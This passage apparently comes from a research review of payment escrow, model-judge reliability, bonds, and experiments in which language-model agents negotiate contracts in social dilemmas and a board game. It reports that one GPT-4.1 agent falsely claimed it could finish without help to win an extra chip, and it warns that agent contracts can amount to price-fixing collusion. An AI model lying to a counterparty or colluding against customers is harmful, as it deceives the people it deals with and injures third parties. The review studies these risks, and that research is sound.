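2. The seller's isolated hardware performs the service, chooses a secret number and encrypts the result with it. It sends the vault the encrypted result and an incomplete signature that the same number would complete.
3. The vault checks the incomplete signature and signs a conditional payment.
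4. The seller reveals the secret number. The vault decrypts the result, passes it to the client and credits the seller.

If the vault stops responding at step 4, the seller can complete the signature and claim its money on the blockchain. This makes the completed signature public, so the vault can work out the secret and decrypt the result. If the vault instead stops after step 2, the seller is not paid for its work, but the client cannot read the result.

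The adaptor signature guarantees only that the seller must reveal the decryption key to get paid. The vault commits to the payment before it can read the result, so it depends on the seller's hardware having run the agreed code and encrypted the real output. A seller who broke into the hardware could encrypt an empty file, reveal the key and get paid.

Li and colleagues assume that this cannot happen, and they exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. This is a strong assumption when the seller, or a company it rents from, has physical possession of the machine. A402 also still relies on a third party, because its users have to trust whoever made the hardware. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* describes hardware of this sort as a third party "by proxy".

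The prototype completed a purchase in 0.34 to 0.37 seconds on average and handled up to 2,875 purchases per second. In these tests, the service waited 0.2 seconds instead of doing real work. The tests ran on one 192-core server, with an artificial delay of 0.01 seconds on each network link. The protocol and the simulated network therefore added about 0.15 seconds, which is little compared with the time a language model would take to write a report.

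In the paper's test of replicated vaults, throughput fell from 781 to 530 purchases per second as the number of copies rose from two to ten, partly because the copies had to coordinate. This is evidence against the paper's prediction that capacity will grow as operators add hardware. Separate vaults for different clients might scale better, since they would not need to agree with each other.

Opening and closing a channel on Ethereum costs $3.35 at the gas and ether prices used above, no matter how many purchases the client makes in between. Li and colleagues calculate that 100 separate x402 payments would cost $95.02, about 28 times as much. But they modelled the x402 figure rather than measuring it, and most agents don't pay Ethereum's fees. At the average fee that Wang and colleagues found on Base and Solana, 100 settlements would cost about 17 cents, or less with batch settlement. A402's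 main advantage over current x402 is therefore its link between payment and delivery.

The blockchain fallback is also too expensive for small sums. Closing the channel without the vault's help would cost a seller $4.67 on Ethereum, so the seller would not do it over one disputed cent, but might if its unpaid earnings in the channel had reached $50.

### How far model judges can be trusted

For the market report, A402 could show that the agreed model ran, but not that the client got good analysis. A model judge does assess quality, but *SoK* gives reasons for caution beyond single models' error rates. The researchers formed every possible panel of one, three, five or seven from eight small models and counted how many of 72 unacceptable answers each panel approved by majority vote.

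Single models approved from 19 to 67 of the answers, while panels of seven approved between 42 and 50. The median was 44 or 45 at every panel size, so larger panels were more predictable but no more accurate. Five of the eight models each approved more than half of the unacceptable answers, so panels deciding by majority tended to do so too.

More accurate judges would make fewer errors, but shared mistakes would still set a minimum error rate. Suppose each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and in half of all cases every judge gives the same answer for the same reason. The whole panel is then wrong in at least 10 per cent of cases, even if it has a thousand members.

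The researchers also had 14 models score 12 answers a second time. The eight local models, set to avoid random variation, gave every answer the same score again. The six models reached through an online service repeated 7 to 12 of their 12 scores. A change from 3 to 4 out of 4 counts as a disagreement here but would not affect the payment, so the verdicts may be steadier than the scores. Still, a provider who appealed to the same model might sometimes win without changing the work.

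### Spot checks and bonds

A thorough check may cost more than a small job is worth. The client can save money by checking a random sample of jobs and requiring the provider to post a bond. Suppose the price of a job is *P*, honest work costs the provider *c*, the client checks each job with probability *p*, and the bond is *B*. For now, assume that checks never err and that a provider who cheats does no work.

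An honest provider earns *P* − *c* and gets its bond back. A cheat earns *P* if nobody checks, but loses the bond and gets no payment if somebody does, so it earns (1 − *p*)*P* − *pB* on average. Honest work pays at least as well when

*p*(*P* + *B*) ≥ *c*.

If the price is 10, honest work costs 6 and the client checks one job in five, a bond of 20 makes honest work and cheating equally profitable, at 4 on average, so the client should ask for a little more. Without a bond, the client would have to check at least three jobs in five. If each check costs 5, the bond reduces average spending on checks from 3 per job to 1.

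The provider must not know which jobs the client will check, or it will do only those properly. The client also has a reason to skip checks once it believes the provider is honest, and a provider that realises this can start cheating. A contract that randomly selects which jobs to check after the provider submits its work would help with both problems, if neither side can influence the selection. Forfeited bonds should not go to the client, which could otherwise profit by rejecting good work.

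### When the check is wrong

Now suppose a check catches bad work with probability *s* and wrongly fails good work with probability *w*. Either verdict costs the provider its payment and its bond. The condition becomes

*p*(*s* − *w*)(*P* + *B*) ≥ *c*.

With *s* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.1, the bond in the example must rise from 20 to 27.5. The honest provider's average profit falls from 4 to 3.25, because it occasionally loses the payment and the bond even though it delivered the service.

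At the smallest bond that deters cheating, these wrongful penalties cost an honest provider

*cw* / (*s* − *w*)

per job on average. The probability of a check does not appear in this expression. Checking less often means fewer wrongful penalties, but the larger bond makes each one proportionally worse. The client cannot make up for a poor judge by using it rarely.

In the test in *SoK*, Qwen3.5 9B had an *s* of about 0.74 and a *w* of about 0.40. If the client used this model to check one report in five, and a provider lost its payment and bond whenever the model did not approve, the bond would have to be about 78. An honest provider would then lose about 7 per job to wrongful penalties, which is more than its profit of 4, so it would turn the work down. The price would have to rise from 10 to about 13 for honest work to break even. Market reports may be easier or harder to judge than the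 answers in that test, so these figures indicate only the rough size of the effect.

Providers can also cheat by delivering lower-quality work. A provider might write the report with a cheaper model and save 3 of its 6 in costs. If a check would catch the difference only 30 per cent of the time and never failed good work, a provider with a bond of 20 would lose 0.2 × 0.3 × 30 = 1.8 on average, less than it saved. Deterring this would take a bond of at least 40, twice the bond needed to deter a provider that does no work.

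## Contracts offered to language models in four social dilemmas

A bond deters cheating only if the agent that posts it takes the possible loss into account. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to a similar device, the side-payment contract, which moves points between players depending on the actions they take. The games were small and software recorded every action, so nobody had to judge the quality of work such as a market report. The models wrote the contracts themselves, and a contract took effect only if every player signed it.

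### The four games

The games are social dilemmas, in which players who each pursue their own interest end up with less than if they had all cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the earlier example of two agents writing reports for each other. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. When both ask $5, either could earn $6 by dropping to $4. The other then has a reason to drop to $3, and both have reason to keep undercutting each other until they reach $2.

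The public goods game has three players, each with one point to keep or put into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally. A contributor therefore gets back only half of the point it put in. Each player ends with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.

In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the investor puts in more money, each gets 10 if the partner shares, but the investor gets 0 and the partner 20 if the partner doesn't. If the investor doesn't put in more, the investor gets 6 and the partner 2 if the partner shares, and each gets 4 if the partner doesn't.

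The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They omitted the games' names and labelled the actions with codes such as A0 and A1, so that the models would reason about the payoffs instead of reciting a textbook answer. This didn't always work. In a sample log, Gemini's output identifies the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" before solving it.

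Without contracts, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but contributed in only about a fifth of public goods games.

### One contract in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player *t* points. If both defect, the two payments cancel. One player's payoffs are now:

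| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | *t* |
| Defect | 3 − *t* | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − *t*, and against a defector if *t* > 1. Both conditions reduce to *t* > 1, which is also the threshold a bond would have to exceed if the contract never made a mistake. With *t* = 2, a player gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

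The models wrote their contracts as one whole number for each action. A positive number means that a player who takes the action receives that payment from the others, and a negative number means that the player pays them. If the contract gives *a* for cooperating and *b* for defecting, a player who switches from defection to cooperation gains *a* − *b* in payments, whatever the other player does. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when *a* − *b* exceeds 1. One sample contract in the prompts gives 5 points for one action and charges 8 for the other. If the rewarded action were cooperation, this would have the same effect as *t* = 13. Even payments this large cancel out when both players cooperate, because each pays the other 5 points.

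Every player proposed a contract, then marked each proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, and the software broke ties at random. The players then decided whether to sign the winning contract before choosing their actions. If anyone refused to sign, they all played the original game.

### Two equilibria

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts can support cooperation among entirely selfish players. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If another combination of actions would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium does, the players can reach those higher payoffs in an equilibrium of the larger game that includes proposing, voting on and signing contracts. This equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning that each player's plan is its best choice at every stage, so it doesn't rest on empty threats.

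In the proof, all players propose a contract under which anyone who takes the agreed action collects a payment from each of the others. The payment is larger than any gain from taking a different action. Everyone votes only for this contract, signs it and takes the agreed action. If a different contract wins or somebody refuses to sign, they all return to the old equilibrium. Each player earns more with the contract than without it, so nobody has a reason to block it.

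Defection by every player also remains an equilibrium. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma expects the other to reject every contract, signing makes no difference, and a player's best choice without a contract is to defect. But this equilibrium is fragile, because a player who signs the contract with *t* = 2 loses nothing if the other refuses and gains a point if the other signs. A player with any doubt about the other's refusal should therefore sign.

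### Why both sides have to accept

Each player could also make a binding promise to pay the other without asking for agreement. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that this often fails, even when everyone knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing and a court enforces every promise.

In one example, two people can each contribute to a public good. Both get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, then contributing is at least as good as holding back, whatever the other person does. If both contribute, the payments cancel and each ends with 2.

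But Ann can do better by changing her promise. She offers Bob 1.1 if he contributes and she does not. She also promises him 3 if she contributes, which more than cancels the 2 he has offered her and gives her a reason to hold back. Bob can see that she won't contribute. He gets −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 by contributing and 0 by holding back, so he contributes. Ann ends with 4 − 1.1 = 2.9, and the two together have 3 instead of 4. Bob could do the same to Ann, so the original pair of promises is unstable.

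If all the payments had to be in one contract that both signed, Bob could refuse Ann's version and hold out for the one that gives him 2. But being able to refuse only guarantees that he does no worse than with no contract, and he would still accept 0.1 if he believed nothing else was on offer. The contracts in *CoopEval* protect him further because each payment or penalty for an action applies to every player who takes it, so Ann could not write one that paid Bob to contribute and penalised her for doing the same.

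Tewolde and colleagues cite this result as showing that one-sided payments will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This claim seems too broad, because the result depends on the payoffs. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, a lone defector gets 3 but would have to pay the other player slightly more than 1 to cooperate. That would leave the defector with slightly less than the 2 it could get from mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie find that one-sided promises work in some games, including certain games about overusing a shared resource.

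An earlier design kept the right to refuse but let only one player make proposals. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) applied it to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, and not to language models. They proved that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players the highest possible total payoff. Defection by every player is not one of these equilibria, because a proposer whose offer was about to fail could add a tiny payment that made accepting strictly better.

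The proposer also takes the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it could demand a signing fee that left the other player with 1, the payoff without a contract, and keep 3 for itself. Letting several agents propose might be fairer, but the guarantee then fails because an agent may reject a contract and wait for its own turn to propose, when it would be in a better position.

In one simulation, agents eat apples that grow only while somebody cleans a nearby river, and a contract pays cleaners for each piece of waste they remove. Agents with contracts earned more in total there than agents that learned separately or could only give each other gifts. In the harder simulations, however, agents with contracts needed a training method that first exposed them to random contracts.

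### How much the models cooperated

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other ways of encouraging cooperation. In repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, and can see the last three rounds. In reputation, players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners. In mediation, players can let a program choose their action based on how many players have delegated to it. The models proposed and voted on mediators as they did with contracts.

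To combine the games, the researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates. Rescaling the average payoff in each game in the same way gives the other columns of this table:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
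| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Contracts did best overall, but almost all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the trust game they did slightly worse than mediation and clearly worse than repetition. The reported ranges for contracts (0.801 ± 0.037) and mediation (0.695 ± 0.082) overlap, and there were only four games, so a different selection of games could easily reverse their order. Contracts' lead over reputation is much less likely to reverse.

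GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to hand their move to the winning mediator even when it was in their interest, which made mediation less effective. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives outright, whereas a player in the reputation games has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. He also cautions that the ranking applies to the versions tested. A reputation system that gave players a definition of good behaviour might do better.

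A fifth game, the stag hunt, supports the idea that contracts are not always the simplest option. In this game, cooperating is already the best reply to a partner who cooperates, so the players only need to coordinate, without payments. The average payoff was 4.33 out of 5 with contracts, 3.67 with no mechanism, and between 4.71 and 4.96 with the other mechanisms. GPT-4o and Qwen3, at 3.53 each, accounted for most of the shortfall.

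### Scores above 1 and Claude's bad run

Each player scores 1 when everyone cooperates, but a single player can score more. For example, a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma scores 2. A player can also score above 1 through a contract, because contracts move points from one player to another. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.138 without reasoning and 1.055 with it. No outcome in these four games gives the players a higher total than full cooperation, so whenever one player scores above 1, another must score below it.

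Suppose the players in the trust game sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 5. If the partner keeps the returns, the investor gets 5 for investing and 4 for holding back, so it invests. The partner gets 10 for sharing and 20 − 5 = 15 for keeping everything, so it keeps everything. Both get more than the 4 they would have had without a contract, but the investor scores only 0.17 and the partner 1.83.

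Claude scored only 0.557 under contracts, although it scored between 0.81 and 0.89 in three of the games. In the public goods game it averaged 0.846 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. The researchers attributed its weak result to Claude being "overly nice" to models that sometimes defected.

One bad run probably explains most of Claude's low average, which was 0.846 ± 0.624 over three runs. If the second number is a standard error, these figures fit two runs of about 1.47, which is close to full cooperation, and one of about −0.40. The averages of Qwen3 and both Gemini models fit two ordinary runs and one in which they earned around 2 or more. The average payoff of all six models hardly varied between runs, so the points Claude lost went to other players. A contract that required a large payment for the wrong action could have caused this transfer. Payments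 did not have to be in proportion to the game's payoffs, and a sample contract in the prompts pays 18 points for a single action, twelve times what full cooperation earns in the public goods game.

If Claude had earned 1.47 in all three runs, its overall score would have been about 0.87. The average loss understates how much an agent can lose by signing a contract, since signing one bad contract erased the gains from many good ones.

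### Selection for higher earners

The scores so far treat all six models as equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares and, over 1,000 steps, raised the share of each model that did better than average against the current mix.

Under contracts, the average score rose from 0.801 to 0.999. Mediation reached 1.000 and repetition 0.992, so contracts lost their lead. Without any mechanism, the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as the calculation phased out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated.

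The average rose because the weaker players became rare, not because any model learned during these steps. GPT-4o would still score only 0.372 against the final mix. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 started with the second-highest earnings and finished with the second-lowest, which suggests that its earnings had depended on models that then became rare. A marketplace might move towards 0.999 if owners can compare agents' earnings and replace the low earners, but it would probably stay closer to 0.801 if people keep adding cheap or outdated agents.

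### Good and bad proposals

The researchers checked how often a proposed contract would make cooperation an equilibrium, and how often it would make cooperation weakly dominant, meaning never worse than any other action and sometimes better. The games differ a good deal in how large the payments have to be. The payoffs imply these minimum advantages for the cooperative action, in whole points:

| | For an equilibrium | For weak dominance |
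|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 1 over asking $4 | 2 over asking $4, and 3 over asking $2 or $3 |
| Trust game | 10 | 10 |

Proposals made cooperation weakly dominant 94 per cent of the time in the public goods game and 81 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The second figure was lower because Qwen3's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium but not weakly dominant. A payment of exactly 1 would have this effect, since it leaves a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Claude's contracts had a similar problem in the traveler's dilemma, perhaps because they discouraged undercutting a seller who asks $5 but not one who asks less.

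Nearly all the models had trouble with the trust game. Claude's proposals succeeded 83 per cent of the time, and the other models' proposals 50 to 67 per cent. A partner gains 10 points more by keeping the returns than by sharing them, so a payment that would be generous in the other games is too small here. But these rates understate how good the contracts were. The 5-point contract above counts as a failure because the partner doesn't share, yet it leaves both players better off and produces the same total as full cooperation.

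Players also agreed on contracts less often in the trust game. In the other three games, at least one contract won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The trust game's players have conflicting interests. The partner prefers a payment of 5, which leaves it with 15, while the investor prefers one above 10, which makes the partner share and gives each of them 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, all contracts that make cooperation dominant lead to the same payoffs, so the players have no such conflict.

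The share of winning contracts that all players signed was even higher than the share of votes in which players agreed on a proposal. One player proposing a sound contract was usually enough, as long as the others recognised it as sound. A poor contract writer could therefore do well when playing with better ones, so the average score is a poor guide to how two poor contract writers would do together.

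### From points to money

The game software saw every action and never made a mistake, whereas an escrow often has to rely on someone's judgment of a report. With a fallible checker, the payment in the prisoner's dilemma would have to grow, just as the bond did. If the checker wrongly fines two honest players equally often, side payments leave neither worse off on average because the players pay each other, whereas both would lose money if the contract destroyed their bonds. But each player also profits from a false verdict against the other, which gives both a reason to deceive or bribe the checker.

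Enforcement was free and certain. Christoffersen and colleagues write that their design has "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because the contract changes the agents' rewards directly. Players couldn't break contracts in *CoopEval* either, since they couldn't withhold a payment or run out of points. On a blockchain, the money has to be in the contract before anyone acts. To guarantee a payment of 10 in the trust game, each player would have to lock up 10 points, as much as it could earn from full cooperation, and also pay network fees. An owner might reasonably refuse to let an agent do this, even if the agent understood the contract well.

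The instruction to maximise points gave every model a clear goal and made a payment count for exactly as much as the researchers intended. An agent working for a company has a vaguer task, and might sacrifice more to avoid a small fine than the fine would cost, or ignore the fine to get the task done. Because the models were told to maximise points, their high rate of defection without contracts is also poor evidence of how models treat each other when nobody has told them to be selfish.

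The researchers ran each combination of models three times. They acknowledge that results for single pairings may not be statistically meaningful, so they emphasise averages over more than 50,000 decisions. In Claude's public goods result, for example, one run changed a model's overall score by about 0.3. For an owner deciding whether to let an agent sign contracts, the chance of such a run matters more than the average, and three runs are far too few to estimate that chance.

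Cooperation between agents can harm others. In the traveler's dilemma, cooperating means two competing sellers both keep their prices at $5. In a real market, the contracts that raised the score in this game from 0.06 to 0.71 would be agreements to fix prices at customers' expense. Tewolde lists collusion and the exploitation of weaker agents by stronger ones among the risks that later tests should measure.

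Unlike agents in later experiments, the models could not discuss terms with each other. The researchers had already listed the separate actions, and the models chose a number for each. By contrast, two agents arranging a market report would first have to agree on what counts as doing the job.

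## Contracts that agents negotiate and write themselves

The models in *CoopEval* could only fill numbers into a ready-made contract. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models discuss the terms first. They used their benchmark CT-Bench, a board game in which players often need each other's resources, to compare terms that software applies with terms left in ordinary language.

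### The game

Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Those two corners are green, and half of the other squares are red and half are blue. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one who doesn't scores nothing.

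The shortest route takes six moves, so a player who pays its own way ends with 10 chips and 70 points. If both finish in six moves, they have 140 points between them however they share the costs, because each chip that one pays for the other simply shifts 5 points. Cooperation raises the total only by getting a stuck player to the goal. The 80 boards differ in who would be stuck:

| Who can finish without help | Boards | Red's score alone | Blue's score alone |
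|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Red | 40 | 70 | 0 |

When neither Red nor Blue can finish alone, each needs exactly two chips from the other, so they bargain as equals. When only Red can finish alone, Blue depends on Red, and Red has no reason to help unless it receives more than it gives, because an even swap leaves it with the 70 points it would have had anyway.

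In the main version of the game, the players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves instead of handing over chips, and either can refuse when the time comes. The researchers told every model to be selfish. They also gave it the best route for each player, so that the game would test bargaining more than path-finding.

### Three forms of contract

Before the first move, the players had up to eight messages in which to agree on a contract. Another model, Qwen-3-235B, acted as judge, with different duties depending on the form:

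| Form | What the players agree on | Who interprets it | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile list ("Prog-Trading") | Which squares each pays for | The judge turns the conversation into a list, which both players must approve | Software transfers the chip when the partner enters the square; a player who cannot pay scores 0 |
| Conversation ("NL-Trading") | Which squares each pays for | The judge rereads the negotiation at every move and decides whether it covers the move | Software transfers the chip if the judge approves |
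| Points ("Prog-Points") | How many points, up to 20, each pays the other for reaching the goal | The judge writes a short record, which both players must approve | Software transfers the points at the end |

The players never wrote a program. The game's software reads the tile list, which has fixed fields for the square, giver, receiver and colour. The points contract can guarantee that Blue will give Red points for getting Blue to the goal, but Red can still choose not to cover the squares Blue needs.

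### From a faulty draft to 70 points each

In one sample negotiation over a tile list, two copies of GPT-4.1, Red and Blue, played on a board where neither could finish alone. Red opened by offering to cover two of Blue's squares if Blue covered two of Red's. One of the squares Red offered to cover was blue, but Red offered a red chip for it, which would have been useless. Blue noticed this, and also falsely claimed that it could finish without help by a longer route. Red accepted the claim and added a green chip, as Blue had demanded.

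Red's next draft was wrong too. It assigned a red chip to the goal, which is green, and left out a red square on Blue's route. If Blue had signed, it would have been stuck three moves from the goal unless Red later chose to help. Blue corrected the list, and both agreed that Blue would supply the chips for three blue squares on Red's route, and Red would supply the chips for two red squares and the green goal on Blue's route.

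Wyse and colleagues don't give the final scores, but they follow from the rules. If both players followed the contract, each would spend three chips on its own route and three on its partner's, ending with 10 chips and 70 points. If neither helped the other, both would score 0. Without the green chip, Red would have ended with 75 points and Blue with 65, so Blue's false claim gained it 5 points and happened to make the scores equal.

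### Results by form of contract

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model played against a copy of itself on all 80 boards, both without a contract and with each form of contract. Each played 320 games, except GPT-4.1, which played the full set five times, for 1,600 games.

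A pair that never cooperated but always finished where it could would get 50 per cent of the maximum total. The averages across the six models were:

| | No contract | Points | Conversation | Tile list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum total | 77% | 78% | 75% | 89% |
| Both players finished | 60% | 62% | 57% | 79% |
| Players accepted a contract | – | 92% | 87% | 80% |
| Both beat their scores alone, where only Red could finish without help | 0% | 10% | 9% | 6% |

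Only the tile list clearly raised the total. All of its average gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without contracts. Qwen-3-30B, for example, rose from 52 to 82 per cent. The other three models had already reached 84 to 97 per cent and hardly changed.

In another version of the game, where the players swapped chips immediately, the tile list raised the average total only from 81 to 84 per cent of the maximum. This fits the idea that contracts help most when one player has to give up chips first and trust the other to do the same later.

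Whether a contract helped also depended on the partner's reliability. On boards where neither could finish alone, GPT-4.1 playing Red with Qwen-3-30B averaged 0 points without a contract and 54 with a tile list. With Haiku 4.5, which kept all its promises to GPT-4.1, the tile list lowered GPT-4.1's average from 69.5 to 60 and the pair's total from 130 to 120. Each average covers only 20 games, but a contract may well be a poor choice with a partner that would have cooperated anyway.

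When only Red could finish alone, the tile list raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change Red's. In 49 per cent of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares. Such an equal split gives Red nothing for its stronger position, which helps explain why it was so rare for both players to beat their solo scores.

Points contracts were more lopsided, with only one player due to receive any points on 39 per cent of the same boards. When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips and routes, Red negotiated an average net payment of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they could not.

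### Why the conversation contract did worse

On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79 per cent of games with a tile list, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with a conversation contract. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them, so they had to arrange the rest during play.

Players with conversation contracts proposed fewer such arrangements, 1.4 per game compared with 3.0 under tile lists. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in their written reasoning 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under tile lists. They seem to have thought their incomplete agreement was complete.

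Wyse and colleagues attribute this to the natural-language form. But players with a tile list also had to approve a short summary, which gave them a chance to notice what was missing. Testing a plain-English summary with the same approval step would show whether the wording or the review made the difference.

The judge's mistakes probably explain little of the gap. Of the 1,155 moves it approved under conversation contracts, it approved three wrongly, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. This count excludes any covered moves it wrongly refused, but players used about the same number of covered squares under both forms of contract, so such refusals were probably uncommon.

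### No deal, a mistaken deal and a bad deal

The models usually reached an agreement. Haiku 4.5 accepted the smallest share of tile lists, 54 per cent, but still reached 93 per cent of the maximum total. Refusing was often sensible, because on a quarter of the boards neither player needed help.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found even more agreement in simulated bargaining between a seller and a buyer, where only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark.

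Contracts that fail to record what the parties meant are harder to count, and Wyse and colleagues give no overall rate. The faulty drafts in the sample negotiation had this problem, but Blue caught the errors before signing. In a sample points contract, Blue agreed to give Red points if Blue reached its goal with what Red called "my assistance". The record has no field for assistance, so software would transfer the points whether or not Red had helped. The omission was harmless on that board because Blue could not finish without Red.

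Agents that wrote real smart contracts would have more ways to make such mistakes. *SolAgent* (2026) describes a specialised system for writing Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts. The system's code passed a benchmark's tests on the first attempt 64.39 per cent of the time, more often than code from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may do better, but a contract can pass its tests and still leave out a condition the parties cared about.

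A bad deal leaves one side worse off than no deal, which is different from a deal that splits the gains unequally. The same sample points contract was unequal. Blue needed one red chip, and Red demanded 20 points for it. Blue offered 5, and Red came down to 18. Blue then asked for 15 but added that it would accept 18, so Red had no reason to lower its price further. If Blue paid 18 points for the chip and both took six-move routes, Red would end with 83 points and Blue with 57. Without a deal, Red would have scored 70 and Blue 0, so both would have gained, and Blue more than Red.

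GPT-4.1 signed every points contract. The contract made helping profitable for Red, but the players still had to arrange the help. In the main version of the game, the two players never both scored more than they would have alone on boards like this one. On boards where neither could finish alone, GPT-4.1's pairs averaged 64 of a possible 70 points each, so they must usually have finished. Yet both players finished in only 46 per cent of all its games under points contracts, which suggests that Blue almost never reached the goal on boards where it depended on Red.

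CT-Bench doesn't report how many contracts left a player with a loss. In the supply-chain negotiations, the least capable group of models accepted unprofitable contracts in 19.2 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.6 per cent for the stronger groups. An agent's owner could guard against this with a program that calculates the profit and blocks any contract that would make a loss, much as a wallet blocks payments over a limit. The owner would have to specify what the goods were worth to them, which is simple in a game but often difficult in business.

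### Exact terms and unforeseen events

Software applies a tile list exactly, but only to the squares on it. If Blue changes its route, Red's promise to pay for a square on the old route is worthless. Players cannot use the list's fields to make a promise such as "I will pay for any two red squares you need". They could write that in a conversation contract, but a judge would then have to keep count and decide whether each move qualified.

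CT-Bench measures the drawbacks of leaving contract terms in natural language but few of the benefits, because the players can see the whole board, no random event changes it, and the prompts supply the best routes. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may do worse in volatile environments, where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

The judge's task was also unusually easy, since it only had to find a square in a conversation. The tests of model evaluators suggest that a judge deciding whether a market report was "useful" would probably make far more mistakes. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents failed to include the contingencies that natural language lets them express.

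Agents can also commit themselves by letting each other read the programs that will choose their actions. This method needs no judge, and a program can respond to many moves by the other side. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs of this kind, so an agent may read another's code and still not understand what it does.

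### Earlier experiments

Researchers had tried contracts between language models on a smaller scale since 2023, building on Christoffersen and colleagues' work with reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) had agents in the video game Minecraft negotiate contracts in ordinary language, and a judge assessed compliance. In one negotiation between two agents, Gizmo would mine iron it valued at 48 emeralds, Glitch would mine diamonds it valued at 30, and Gizmo would pay Glitch 10 emeralds, leaving them with 38 and 40. Glitch did not subtract the payment from Gizmo's total, calculated the split as 48 to 40, and asked for more. They settled on a payment of 11 emeralds.

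In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents set the size of a penalty in otherwise fixed contracts. Total rewards tripled in a prisoner's dilemma, and rose by 40 per cent in a public goods game and 33 per cent in an apple-harvesting game. Each result comes from five or ten runs. When agents in the apple game could also choose their contract partners and how long a contract lasted, they did worse, apparently because GPT-4 could not use the extra freedom well.

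In *Use Your Words*, Schiavone tested written contracts that nobody enforced, using two Gemini 2.0 models and three runs. The models always reached an agreement. In a three-player game with a maximum total of 40 points, they earned 25 to 30 by taking turns one at a time and missed the better plan of taking turns in pairs.

### Contracts on an actual blockchain

None of these experiments used a blockchain. As of October 2026, no published experiment with measured results appears to have had language-model agents negotiate contracts that a public blockchain then executed. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) also notes that researchers mostly evaluate agents away from blockchains.

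A research project by Marro, Huang and La Malfa may come closest to agents negotiating and writing their own contracts. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview for the British research funder ARIA, Marro says the team showed that agents can turn their agreements into smart contracts and deploy them on blockchains. He doesn't give the number of trials, the success rate or any losses, or say whether the blockchains were public or simulated.

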